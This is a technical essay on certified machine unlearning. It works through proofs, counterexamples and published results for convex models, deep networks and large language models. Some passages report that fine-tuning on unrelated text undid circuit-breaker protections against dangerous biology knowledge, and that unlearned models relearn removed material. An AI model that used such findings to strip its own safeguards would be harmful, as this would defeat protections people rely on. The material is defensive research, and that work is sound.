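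Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, propose separating two kinds of request. The first names data to delete, and a method succeeds if its model matches one retrained without that data. The second follows from a policy about what a model should or shouldn't do, and a method succeeds if its model complies with that policy. Yoon, Jun and No object to calling both "machine unlearning" because readers then can't tell whether a method aims to match retraining or only to change a model's answers to certain prompts.

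For a policy, a certificate could be a statistical limit on behaviour. If a model names the breed correctly in 10 of 500 randomly chosen photographs, its accuracy on photographs from the same source is below about 3.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Calculating this limit requires no training data or retrained model, but the limit holds only for that source and that way of asking. Tan and Gong's own method reduced the model's accuracy on the forgotten breeds to 2 per cent in the first collection of photographs, but in the second the model kept almost three quarters of its original accuracy on them.

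## Can the certificates be extended to deep networks?

CLIP is a deep network, like most models from which people would want to remove a concept. The certificates for records, features and labels rely on a strongly convex loss, where a small gradient residual means that the model is close to the only one retraining could produce. In a deep network, a small residual doesn't guarantee this, even when the corrected data are fully specified.

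### Two weights are enough to break the proof

Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the only training example has input 1 and label 1, the squared loss is

(ab − 1)²

Its gradient is (2b(ab − 1), 2a(ab − 1)), which is zero whenever ab = 1. So (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (1000, 0.001) all have a gradient residual of zero, although even the first two are 1.12 apart. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), where the network predicts 0 for every input. The company therefore can't tell from a residual of zero how far its model is from the retrained one, or whether the model fits the data at all.

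The Newton step fails too, because the Hessian at (1, 1) has no inverse. Both of its rows are (2, 2), so the loss has no curvature in the direction where a grows and b shrinks by the same amount.

For linear models, a penalty on large weights solves this problem. Adding ¼(a² + b²) here makes the Hessian invertible at the minimum, but it leaves two minimisers, near (0.87, 0.87) and (−0.87, −0.87). They make identical predictions because the signs cancel, yet they are 2.45 apart. Gradient descent reaches the first from (0.01, 0.01) and the second from (−0.01, −0.01), so a gap of 0.03 between starting weights grows almost ninetyfold.

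The definition of certified unlearning still makes sense for this network. With random starting weights, retraining ends near each minimiser half the time, and an unlearning method could match that distribution. But the convex proof relies on bounding the distance to one retrained model and covering it with noise. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, covering a distance of 2.45 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 106 in each weight, whereas the weights are 0.87.

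### Adding curvature to the Newton step

Zhang and colleagues change the Newton step by adding the same amount of curvature in every direction:

θ₁ = θ₀ − (H + λI)⁻¹g

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ affects only the update, not the training loss.

The two-weight network with the penalty shows why this can help. At (0.1, 0.1), the curvature towards the nearer minimiser is −1.44. Because it is negative, an ordinary Newton step goes the wrong way and lands almost exactly on (0, 0). With λ = 3, the step goes the right way, to about (0.195, 0.195). With λ = 1, the added curvature is too small, so the step overshoots (0, 0) and lands at (−0.24, −0.24), on the side of the other minimiser. The theorem therefore requires λ to be larger than the largest absolute curvature.

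Zhang and colleagues also limit the length of the weight vector to C during training. They then prove that the updated weights are at most

2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

from the retrained ones. M caps how fast the Hessian changes as the weights move, and λ_min is the curvature in the least curved direction, which can be negative in a deep network.

This bound is informative only if λ_min exceeds MC. Otherwise the formula gives at least 2C, and two weight vectors of length at most C can never be more than 2C apart anyway. The company would then get an equal or better guarantee by skipping the update and adding enough noise to cover 2C.

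Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this reading. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with C = 20, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the full calculated bound from about 35,000 to 43.8, close to 2C. The true distance from the retrained network fell only from 26.51 to 26.17. A larger λ makes the update step shorter, so the update that moved the network least also left it closest to the retrained one.

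They tested three image networks, the largest of which was ResNet-18, with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. Each test deleted 1,000 randomly chosen records. Unlearning was more than ten times faster than retraining and barely reduced accuracy. ResNet-18's accuracy on house numbers, for example, fell from 93.3 to 92.9 per cent. But the convolutional network also kept its accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-10 images, classifying 88.0 per cent of them correctly before the update and 87.8 per cent after it. After retraining, the figure was 82.7 per cent.

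Accuracy stayed high because the noise was tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each weight of the two larger networks. Zhang and colleagues report ε between 100 and 5,000 for δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, the factor e^ε is a 44-digit number, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, and at δ = 1 any two procedures meet the definition. Their formula appears to give an even larger ε for ResNet-18, about 90,000 at δ = 0.1. Reaching ε = 1 at δ = 0.0001 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 174 in each weight, but the network's whole weight vector has a length of at most 20.

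The company can't measure the constants in the bound either. Zhang and colleagues set M to 1 and λ_min to 0 by hand, and they acknowledge that this can make the calculated ε imprecise. They estimated the largest curvature of their smallest network at about 12, but used λ = 1 in the main test. They argue that a smaller λ only makes the bound larger. That is true if λ_min is 0, but a direction with curvature below −1 would send the step the wrong way, as in the two-weight network. For ResNet-18, M doesn't exist, because the layers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has no second derivative at zero.

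### Covering the starting point with noise

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid constants that nobody can measure. Their method first shortens the network's weight vector to a length of at most C₀. It then continues training on the retained data, but shortens every gradient to at most C₁ and adds normally distributed noise after every step:

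θ_{t+1} = θ_t − γ(shortened gradient + λθ_t) + noise

The learning rate is γ, and λ is now an ordinary penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

The certificate comes from comparing a run that starts from the original network with one that starts from a retrained network. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. In ordinary training, a non-convex loss can multiply this gap at every step, as it did in the two-weight network. With shortened gradients, each step can add at most 2γC₁ to the gap, whatever the loss. The penalty shrinks the gap, and the noise hides what remains. The company can then train on the retained data without noise and keep the certificate, because this training only processes a model that is already certified.

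Without the penalty, T steps need noise with variance

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The company chooses every number in this formula. Earlier methods for non-convex losses require the company to know how fast the gradient can change. Koloskova and colleagues point out that one of them, Rewind-to-Delete, needs noise that grows exponentially with that rate.

The noise is still very large. With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise per step is smallest at T = 200, where its standard deviation in each weight is about 29. Adding all the noise at once would require a standard deviation of 194. But over 200 steps the noise accumulates to a standard deviation of about 407, so spreading it out doesn't reduce the total. It only lets training repair some of the damage between steps.

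A second version of the method shortens the whole weight vector instead of the gradient at every step. Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on networks with 4,000 and 20,000 weights, deleting a random 10 per cent of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many passes over the data the larger network needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Shortened gradients | Shortened weights |
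|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving shrinks as the target accuracy rises, and 50 per cent is low for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network reached 83 per cent.

Koloskova and colleagues attribute the saving to useful information that survives from the original network, but their theorem implies that little of it can survive. The theorem sets no conditions on how the original network was trained, so the guarantee holds for any two starting networks, including an untrained one. The noise must therefore hide what the network learned from the retained data as thoroughly as what it learned from the deleted data. If the unlearned network almost always reaches 40 per cent accuracy within ten passes, an untrained network given the same noisy steps and further training must also do so at least 37 per cent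 of the time, because the guarantee lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about e^ε, which is 2.7 here.

In one run with published settings, halving the weights at each of 30 steps shrank the original weights to about a billionth of their size. The clipped gradients could add at most 0.2 to the length of the weight vector, while the noise had a typical length of about 41. Accuracy dropped to almost zero, yet after about one pass of ordinary training, the network overtook one being retrained from scratch. The scale of the random weights may explain part of this head start, and training from pure noise of the same size would show how much.

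### More weights, more noise

Shortening the whole weight vector needs the least noise when the company can't use a small learning rate. With ε close to 1 and δ = 0.00001, about 12 steps are enough, and the standard deviation of the noise in each weight is about 1.34 times the maximum length of the weight vector. However, every weight receives this noise, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights:

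| Number of weights | Length of the noise relative to the longest allowed weight vector |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 85 times |
| 20,000 | 190 times |
| 11 million | 4,400 times |
| 7 billion | 112,000 times |

Allowing longer weight vectors doesn't help, because the noise grows in proportion.

Less noise would be needed if the original and the retrained network were proven to be close. But in a network with 11 million weights, the noise would be shorter than the weight vector only if the distance between the two networks were below about 1/16,000 of that vector's length. This figure assumes ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and the standard formula for adding noise once. Koloskova and colleagues name the number of weights as a limitation of their method.

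### Storing a vector for every record

A company could instead prepare for deletions during training. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, keep one vector v for each training record u. It estimates how the final weights would differ if u had been missing from the start. Training updates v after every step:

v ← (I − ηH)v + (η/B)∇ℓ(u, θ)

Here η is the learning rate, B is the number of records in the current batch, and H is the Hessian on that batch. The second term appears only when u is in the batch. To delete u, the company adds v to the finished weights.

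The records 2, 4 and 9 can serve as an example again, with one weight θ that starts at 0, no penalty, and two steps at a learning rate of 0.5 on the average loss. Training moves θ to 2.5 and then to 3.75. After the first step, the vector for the 9 is −9/6 = −1.5. The second step halves this to −0.75 and adds (2.5 − 9)/6, which gives −1.83. Deleting the 9 changes the trained weight from 3.75 to 1.92, while retraining with the same steps but without the 9 gives 1.67. The estimate is slightly off because H still includes the curvature from the deleted record, but this error matters less in larger batches.

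The method uses only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient, so it never has to form or invert the Hessian. It also works if training stops before reaching a minimum. The original and retrained runs share their starting weights and data order, so the reference doesn't depend on a random choice between minimisers.

The vectors for several records can be added together, so a deletion takes milliseconds. Preparing the vectors takes much longer. The time is proportional to n²d for n records and d weights, compared with nd for one ordinary pass over the data. With 50,000 records, preparation takes on the order of 50,000 times as long as one pass. For a network with 11 million weights, the vectors would fill about 2.2 terabytes at four bytes per number, while a full Hessian would fill 484 terabytes.

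Qiao and colleagues state that their guarantee also covers non-convex losses. But when they compare their method with earlier ones and find that the error shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, they assume the same conditions as those earlier methods, whose analyses are convex. Where the curvature is negative, the factor I − ηH can make v grow. Near (0, 0) in the two-weight network with the penalty, the curvature is −1.5 in one direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step there multiplies v, and any error in it, by up to 1.15. After 50 such steps, the error could be a thousand times larger.

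### A proof for gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the data to be forgotten, is one of the most common uncertified methods for deep networks. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) prove that a single step of gradient ascent can work under certain conditions. Their network has two layers, and training changes only the first.

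The proof uses the fact that long training with the logistic loss pushes such a network towards a solution of a simpler problem. Among all weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label, find the shortest weight vector. A point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, or KKT point. There the weights are a sum over the training examples:

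θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇N(xᵢ, θ)

N is the network's output, yᵢ is the label (1 or −1), and λᵢ is the weight of example i in the sum. Gradient ascent on example i subtracts a multiple of yᵢ∇N(xᵢ, θ), which removes that example's term from the sum if the step length is right.

For a linear model with two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled 1, training gives the weights (1, 1). An ascent step that subtracts the second example leaves (1, 0), which is the exact retrained solution. Suppose there is also a third example, (0.6, 0.8), labelled 1. The weights (1, 1) already give it a score of 1.4, so it has no term in the sum. Retraining without (0, 1) would now give (1, 0.5), but the ascent step still gives (1, 0), which gives the third example a score of only 0.6.

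The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that all examples are nearly perpendicular to each other. This is plausible for random data in many dimensions, but images of the same class usually have a lot in common. Even for normally distributed examples, the probability bound that Melamed and colleagues give provides no guarantee with 1,000 examples unless each has at least about 7,000 coordinates, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

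Their guarantee is also of a different kind. It requires the unlearned weights to point in nearly the same direction as some approximate KKT point for the retained data, which Melamed and colleagues describe as a necessary condition for successful unlearning. A non-linear network can have several such points. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are KKT points with opposite directions. The method adds no noise, so it doesn't provide (ε, δ)-indistinguishability.

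### Freezing most of the network

The convex certificate applies to a deep network if only the last layer changes, as in the scene classifier of Guo and colleagues. The company freezes the earlier layers, called the encoder, and trains a logistic regression on the encoder's representations, so the noise depends only on the size of the last layer. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, the last layer has about 5,000 weights, while the whole network has about 11 million.

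Koloskova and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 with a small three-layer network, which makes the loss non-convex again, and applied their method to that network. The encoder was pretrained on public ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 85 per cent accuracy in nine passes, about 10 per cent faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60 per cent in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. With differential privacy strong enough to cover the whole forget set, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed below 20 per cent for all 50 passes, even with ε = 50.

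They describe the certificate as covering the whole model because the encoder is public and doesn't change. As with the scene classifier, this holds only if the encoder was not trained on the data the request is meant to remove.

### Do these certificates cover features, labels and classes?

Zhang et al. and Koloskova et al. deleted only randomly chosen records in their tests, and Melamed et al. focus on a single record. Some of the proofs would still extend beyond these cases.

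Noisy training extends most easily. Its proof requires the later gradients to come from the corrected data, but doesn't depend on how those data differ from the original. The company could delete the "refer" class, correct a manager's decisions or blank the gender column, then run the same noisy steps on the corrected table. The required noise would be the same as for a single record. The noise hides the entire original network, which explains both the method's generality and its drawback.

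A frozen encoder also allows such changes. To revoke gender, the company blanks the column, computes new representations for the affected applicants, and replaces the old ones in the last layer's training data. If the representations have length at most 1, each replacement changes the gradient of a binary logistic regression by at most 2. The bounds for large requests then apply as before, but the encoder keeps whatever it learned from the gender column.

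Stored vectors suit classes better than features. To remove a class, the company can add up the vectors for all its records, although the errors add up too. To correct a feature or label, the company also needs to know the effect of training on the corrected record, which it would have had to compute during the original training. It could prepare for a few foreseeable corrections, such as flipping a yes-or-no label, but not for every possible one.

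*SoK*, the survey from May 2026, lists one certified method designed for features in non-convex models, by Yang, Li and Wang (2025). It shuffles the unwanted feature's values between rows and then fine-tunes the network on the shuffled data. Shuffling the gender column breaks its link with the decisions but leaves any proxies for gender in place.

The survey counts 11 papers on certified unlearning for non-convex models and 98 on methods without certificates. It concludes that convex methods scale poorly to deep networks, and that many non-convex methods depend on smooth losses or positive curvature, which modern networks may not have. Noisy fine-tuning drops these assumptions, so the survey considers it more applicable to large models. But the noise still grows with the number of weights, and the largest network that Koloskova and colleagues unlearned in full had 20,000 weights.

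*SoK* also proves a new result about relearning. Take one retrained network, add random noise to its weights many times, and measure its accuracy on the forgotten data each time. These measurements limit how much accuracy a small change to the weights, of length at most η, can restore. The limit carries over to a certified unlearned network with probability at least

e^(−ε) · (P − δ)

where P is the probability that retraining ends within η of the network that was measured. At ε = 1, this is at most 37 per cent even if P = 1.

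For deep networks, P may be close to zero. The survey's attacks on image classifiers moved the weights by a distance of 0.4 or 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues' updated and retrained networks were about 26 apart. If two retrained networks are typically that far from each other, the theorem gives no guarantee about relearning, however small ε is.

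## Which further assumptions fail for large language models?

Certifying unlearning in a large language model would require more than handling non-convex losses. The proofs for records, features and labels also assume that someone can locate the unwanted data, list all of it and specify how retraining would run. Guarantees about internal representations also assume that the network stays fixed. Suppose the hiring company now uses a language model to read cover letters and wants to remove everything the model has learned about career breaks for childcare. The company would have trouble meeting each of these assumptions.

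### Text has no column for a topic

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The company can correct the dataset by overwriting the digits of a telephone number, as in the earlier test with *Alice in Wonderland*. This doesn't work for a topic, because a search for "career", "break" or "childcare" would miss "I stayed at home until my daughter started school". Blocking certain words in the model's output has the same weakness as switching off the "refer" output.

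The company would have to build its own definition of the topic, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their first filter flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list, which they generated with another language model from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their second filter, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, selects which flagged documents to remove.

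In the last stage of pretraining, the first filter alone removed 9.36 per cent of the documents, and both filters together removed 4.96 per cent. The two settings give different corrected datasets for the same topic, and so different reference models. A certificate would have to be tied to one of these models, and it would then cover the topic as that setting defines it, including its filtering mistakes.

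### Requests leave documents out

Even a good filter requires access to the training data. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the facts or abilities someone asks to remove may come from unknown records, and that a forget set chosen for convenience can omit some of the records that contributed to them.

The survey also covers the notes that some assistants store on earlier conversations and consult later. No list of training documents would contain these notes. If the company's assistant has saved an applicant's story in its notes, changing the model's weights will not remove it, so the company has to delete the stored entry.

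Even with a complete list of the documents that state a fact, unlearning them may not remove the fact. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) find in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that a model which no longer recalls a fact directly can often reconstruct it from related facts. Suppose the company deletes every document saying that Ana had a stroke in 2019. The remaining documents mention that Ana is Ben's only sister, and that Ben's sister had a stroke in 2019. A model retrained on them could infer that Ana had the stroke, so a perfectly certified model could too.

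Wang and colleagues respond by mapping the related facts that a model knows and also unlearning some of the supporting ones. They report much deeper forgetting with little loss of usefulness. But the company would then remove facts that nobody asked it to remove, such as who Ben's sister is, and a certificate would need a rule for which of these belong in the forget set.

### The reference model is too expensive to train

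For a convex model, the company never has to train the retrained reference model, because the gradient residual bounds the unlearned model's distance from it. No such bound is available for a language model, and the obvious check is to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Large models train on several trillion tokens, so retraining for each request is infeasible. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes the retrained model as a reference for evaluation only.

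Researchers therefore usually test unlearning on fine-tuning data, because repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute. They take a pretrained model, fine-tune it on a small dataset, unlearn part of that dataset, and compare the result with the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the rest.

*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) audits deletion from fine-tuned models. Its reference run uses the same base model, settings and random seed as the original run and leaves out only the forget set. The base model stays frozen, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The paper acknowledges that this reference gives no information about the unknown pretraining data. Its forget sets consist of papers and book passages that the benchmarks label as likely pretraining data for the base model, so the reference model has probably already trained on them.

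A certificate for the adapter alone would have the same gap. An adapter with a million weights would also need noise about 1,300 times as long as the longest weight vector allowed, according to the formula for shortened weight vectors in the previous section.

Differential privacy would limit each record's influence without a reference run. However, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, points out that developers have to apply it during training, so it can't help with a model already in use.

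### Training happens in stages

Developers usually pretrain a language model on general text, then train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and reason. The order of these stages affects the final weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this dependence affects unlearning methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent.

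Gradient ascent can widen the gap between two models trained in different orders. For example, each model might have a single weight θ and one example to forget, with input 1 and label y. At a learning rate of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent on the squared error replaces θ with θ + 0.1(θ − y), which multiplies the gap between the two weights by 1.1. A gap of 0.1 becomes 11.7 after 50 steps, so the two models can't both end up near the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap also grows exponentially for linear regression with many weights.

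They then fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders. The dataset to be unlearned had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the refusal training had come first, but only by 2.9 if it had come last. Across the models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics varied by over 20 per cent depending on the order.

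This result doesn't rule out certificates. Yu and colleagues exclude certified methods from their claim, along with methods that use the retained data. They also assume a single target for both models, whereas certified unlearning compares each model with one retrained by the same procedure on corrected data. But the company then has to know the full procedure, including the order of its stages.

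A company that retrains a model without a deleted document may also have to replace training data that the old model generated. In later stages of training, developers often train a model on its own answers, for example by rewarding the better ones. These answers can contain information from the deleted document. To repeat such a stage faithfully, the company would have to generate new answers with the retrained model and rate them again.

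*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition of certified unlearning to models that learn one task after another and receive deletion requests along the way. Under this definition, the model has to match a retrained one at every point. In ordinary training, a solution with lower error usually makes unlearning easier. With successive tasks, the paper finds a conflict between remembering earlier tasks and removing data from them efficiently.

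### Exact deletion by replay

If the company records its training run, it can repeat the run. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, describes a system that fixes, before training starts, which examples go into each small batch and which random seed and learning rate the batch uses. To delete some examples, the system returns to the last checkpoint saved before any of them appeared. It then repeats the rest of the planned training, replacing each deleted example with a blank sequence that has no weight in the loss.

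Abdullah X compared the result with a separate run of the same plan with the same blanks. For Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, every number in the model and in the optimiser's memory matched after a random 5 per cent of the examples were deleted. The same was true for Llama 3.2 1B after 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors were deleted. Relative to that separate run, the certificate has ε = 0 and δ = 0. It doesn't require convexity because the method actually retrains the model.

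However, the reference is only one of several reasonable choices. The plan with blanks keeps the original batches, but the company could also pack the remaining examples into new, full batches. Abdullah X tried this with a smaller Pythia model and got different weights from the plan with blanks in all four deletion tests, although neither run used the deleted examples. "The model trained without these examples" can therefore refer to more than one set of weights.

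The guarantee also covers only the recorded part of training. In these tests, the recorded part was further training of a publicly available model, so a copy of a deleted example in the earlier pretraining data would still influence the model. The method can't be applied to a model whose developers kept no record of its training.

Repeating the training from the first deleted example onward can also take a lot of compute. If k deleted examples lie at random positions in a single pass over the data, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the run. The company therefore has to repeat, on average, half of the training for one deleted example, 90 per cent for nine and 99.75 per cent for 400. Little compute is needed only if all the deleted examples come late in the run.

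Abdullah X mentions three other systems that limit the computation needed for deletion by keeping data separate from the start. S3T confines different data to different adapter components, LMEraser divides private data among separately trained prompts, and a scheme by Muresanu and colleagues replaces fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, which the developer can remove. All three make exact deletion practical for the data used to adapt a model, but not for its pretraining data.

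### What does Forgetting-MarI prove?

With replay, whoever lists the examples chooses what to forget. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a version for language models of Xu and Strohmer's earlier information-based approach to features. It tries to separate what the forget set adds from what the remaining text already supports. The paper gives the example of two newspaper reports of one event, only one of which the developer may use. The model should lose the other report's phrasing and keep the facts that appear in both.

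For each position in the text, let p_r be the model's average prediction for the next token across the retained texts, p_u the same average across the texts to forget, and p_d the mixture of the two, weighted by the amount of text in each set. The marginal information I measures how different p_d and p_r are. If we choose one of these two distributions at random and draw a token from it, I is the mutual information between the token and the choice. It is zero if p_d and p_r are the same. The method fine-tunes the model to make I small while keeping its predictions on retained text close to the original ones.

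The main theorem concerns the scores that many detectors use to decide whether a text was in the training data. Let S(u, u) be the average negative log-probability of the tokens of a text u, each predicted from the preceding tokens of u. Let S(u, r) be the same average when the model instead sees the preceding tokens of a retained text r. Then

|S(u, u) − S(u, r)| ≤ 2√2 · √I / (γ(1 − a))

where a is the share of retained text in the mixture, and γ is the lowest probability that the model gives to any token of u in either setting. If half of the text is retained and γ = 0.01, keeping the gap below 0.1 requires I to be below about 0.00000003. Rare names and numbers can have far lower probabilities than 0.01, and then the requirement is stricter still.

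Having a small gap is also different from matching a retrained model. Suppose the text to forget is "The capital of France is Paris" and the retained text is "My brother is learning the piano". A model retrained without the first sentence would still give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", because it learned this from other text. It would give "Paris" almost no probability after "My brother is learning the", so its gap would be large. To close the gap, a model would have to ignore the preceding words. The bound makes more sense when the two texts run in parallel, like the newspaper reports, and Xu and colleagues recommend this version of the method for text with aligned contexts.

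A second version, recommended for mixed text, averages the predictions over all positions before comparing them. Its guarantee covers the average probability of each word, so it can miss memorisation completely. Suppose a model has memorised "Ann 4719", which it should forget, and "Bob 9174", which it may keep. Its average predictions for the two texts are the same because the numbers contain the same digits. The marginal information is therefore zero, even though the model can still recite Ann's number.

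Xu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned each model on a book, then unlearned part of the book. In their main tests, the resulting model was about as accurate on forgotten, retained and new text as a model fine-tuned only on the retained part, and a detector based on the models' confidence gave similar results for both.

In another test, GPT-2 had to forget the sentences about three Harry Potter characters, one character after another. After the third request, the share of next tokens that it predicted correctly was as follows:

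| Method | Forgotten sentences (average) | Retained sentences | Another book in the series | Perplexity on encyclopaedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 10% | 49% | 29% | 34 billion |
| Gradient difference | 14% | 78% | 32% | 61,550 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46% | 80% | 33% | 40 |
| Forgetting-MarI | 15% | 60% | 35% | 39 |

Forgetting-MarI damaged the rest of the model far less than the two gradient methods did. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer other answers, made it forget much less. But a model that had never seen the forgotten sentences would probably predict them about as well as it predicts another book in the series, which is 35 per cent here. After Forgetting-MarI the figure was 15 per cent, so the method seems to have removed more than the sentences had added.

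Xu and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their bounds and the observed performance, and say they can't yet explain with certainty how the method reaches the retrained reference. The theorem limits scores for listed texts. It doesn't compare distributions of weights, so it doesn't protect against someone who trains the model further.

### Evidence of deletion without a proof

Tiwary and colleagues ask what evidence a provider could give a user that it has unlearned their data. They measure how much less likely each response is under the unlearned model than under the original, and check whether this difference separates the user's data from the data that should stay. They also measure forgetting, the quality of retained answers, and whether outsiders can tell from the model's responses what it has unlearned. None of the eleven methods they compared did well on all four measures.

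Their remedy trains the model directly to increase the measured change on the forget set. To answer a user's question, it then generates a draft with the original model and discards the draft if it is much less likely under the unlearned model. This improved results on questions about invented authors for models with up to 8 billion weights.

This is weak evidence of removal. A provider that trains a model to score well on an audit has shown that the model changed, but the change may not resemble the effect of retraining. The original model also still writes every draft and retains everything it learned from the user's data. Anyone who obtained the weights of the whole system would have the original model too.

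The guarantees for language models therefore look like this:

| Work | What it establishes | What it removes | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah X | The same weights as a specified rerun | Listed examples from recorded training | 2.8 billion weights |
| Xu and colleagues | A limit on differences in output scores | Influence of listed texts on those scores | About 1 billion weights |
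| Tiwary and colleagues | A measured change, without a proof | Listed questions and answers | 8 billion weights |

None of them certifies that a concept is gone.

### Released weights change

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, and an eraser fitted to the original network may then no longer work.

O'Brien and colleagues observed a similar problem with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning the protected models on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the protection. Models that had never trained on the dangerous material did not gain knowledge of it from this fine-tuning.

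As with class unlearning, a model with certified weights could still relearn the topic about as easily as the retrained reference could, so the protection depends on how easily the reference learns it.

### How far does the reference itself get?

A perfect certificate for unlearning a topic would guarantee that the model is equivalent to one trained on data with that topic filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained such filtered models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation.

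The tests used harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their general knowledge was unaffected. Filtering also lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though less than circuit breaking did. Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. In the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing.

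The filtered models also resisted relearning. Several hundred steps of further training or fewer usually undo protections that developers add after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, and they were still more resistant than the alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms, since it is about 1/1,800 of the text the models had seen in pretraining. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be collecting enough good material.

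However, the filtered models could still use information supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied text. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but had not removed the general ability to read and apply a biology text.

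Filtering may also work less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text. These models were not consistently harder to make toxic through fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes most of it. A model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from many sources, or produce it without any specialist knowledge. The hiring company's topic is probably closer to a tendency, since the idea of a parent staying at home appears in all sorts of text.

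These models were small by current standards and were not trained to follow instructions. The tests also can measure only how much knowledge a particular attack recovers, and a better attack might recover more.

### Matching the outputs doesn't prevent relearning

Making an existing model behave like a filtered one might give similar protection to filtering with less compute. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the first model to reproduce the second one's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost the same.

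When both models were later trained on Korean, the first learned it much faster. Its outputs had matched those of a model that had never seen Korean, but its weights still contained something that made Korean easier to learn. The same happened with models that were supposed to know addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division. *SoK* found similarly shallow forgetting in its experiments on images and text.

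When the imitating model started from random weights, however, it relearned about as slowly as the English-only model. The method also worked when Lee and colleagues had no filtered model to imitate and used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher, although the protection was weaker where the teacher had unlearned poorly.

This suggests a possible way to get a certificate. The new model's weights depend on the teacher only through its outputs on the training texts. If those outputs were (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a filtered model's outputs, the new model's weights would be indistinguishable from those of a model that had imitated the filtered one. This argument doesn't apply to a model that starts from the old weights. Lee and colleagues don't prove a bound of this kind, and a small average difference between outputs wouldn't be enough. Exact probabilities can identify a model even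 if they differ only in the sixth decimal place, so the teacher's outputs would need added noise.

Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They shrank the unlearned model's weights, added random noise, and trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method came close to filtered retraining with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

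The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model with about 2 billion weights. It again slowed relearning, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about 5 per cent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in its original training.

### What if someone can list the content?

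Most of these difficulties come from trying to remove a topic, but many requests are much narrower. Suppose the company fine-tunes a language model on its own applicants' letters, and one applicant withdraws consent. The company knows which letters are hers, so the forget set is complete. If it kept a record of the fine-tuning run, it also has a well-defined reference. She wants the effect of including her letters removed, which is exactly what a certificate covers.

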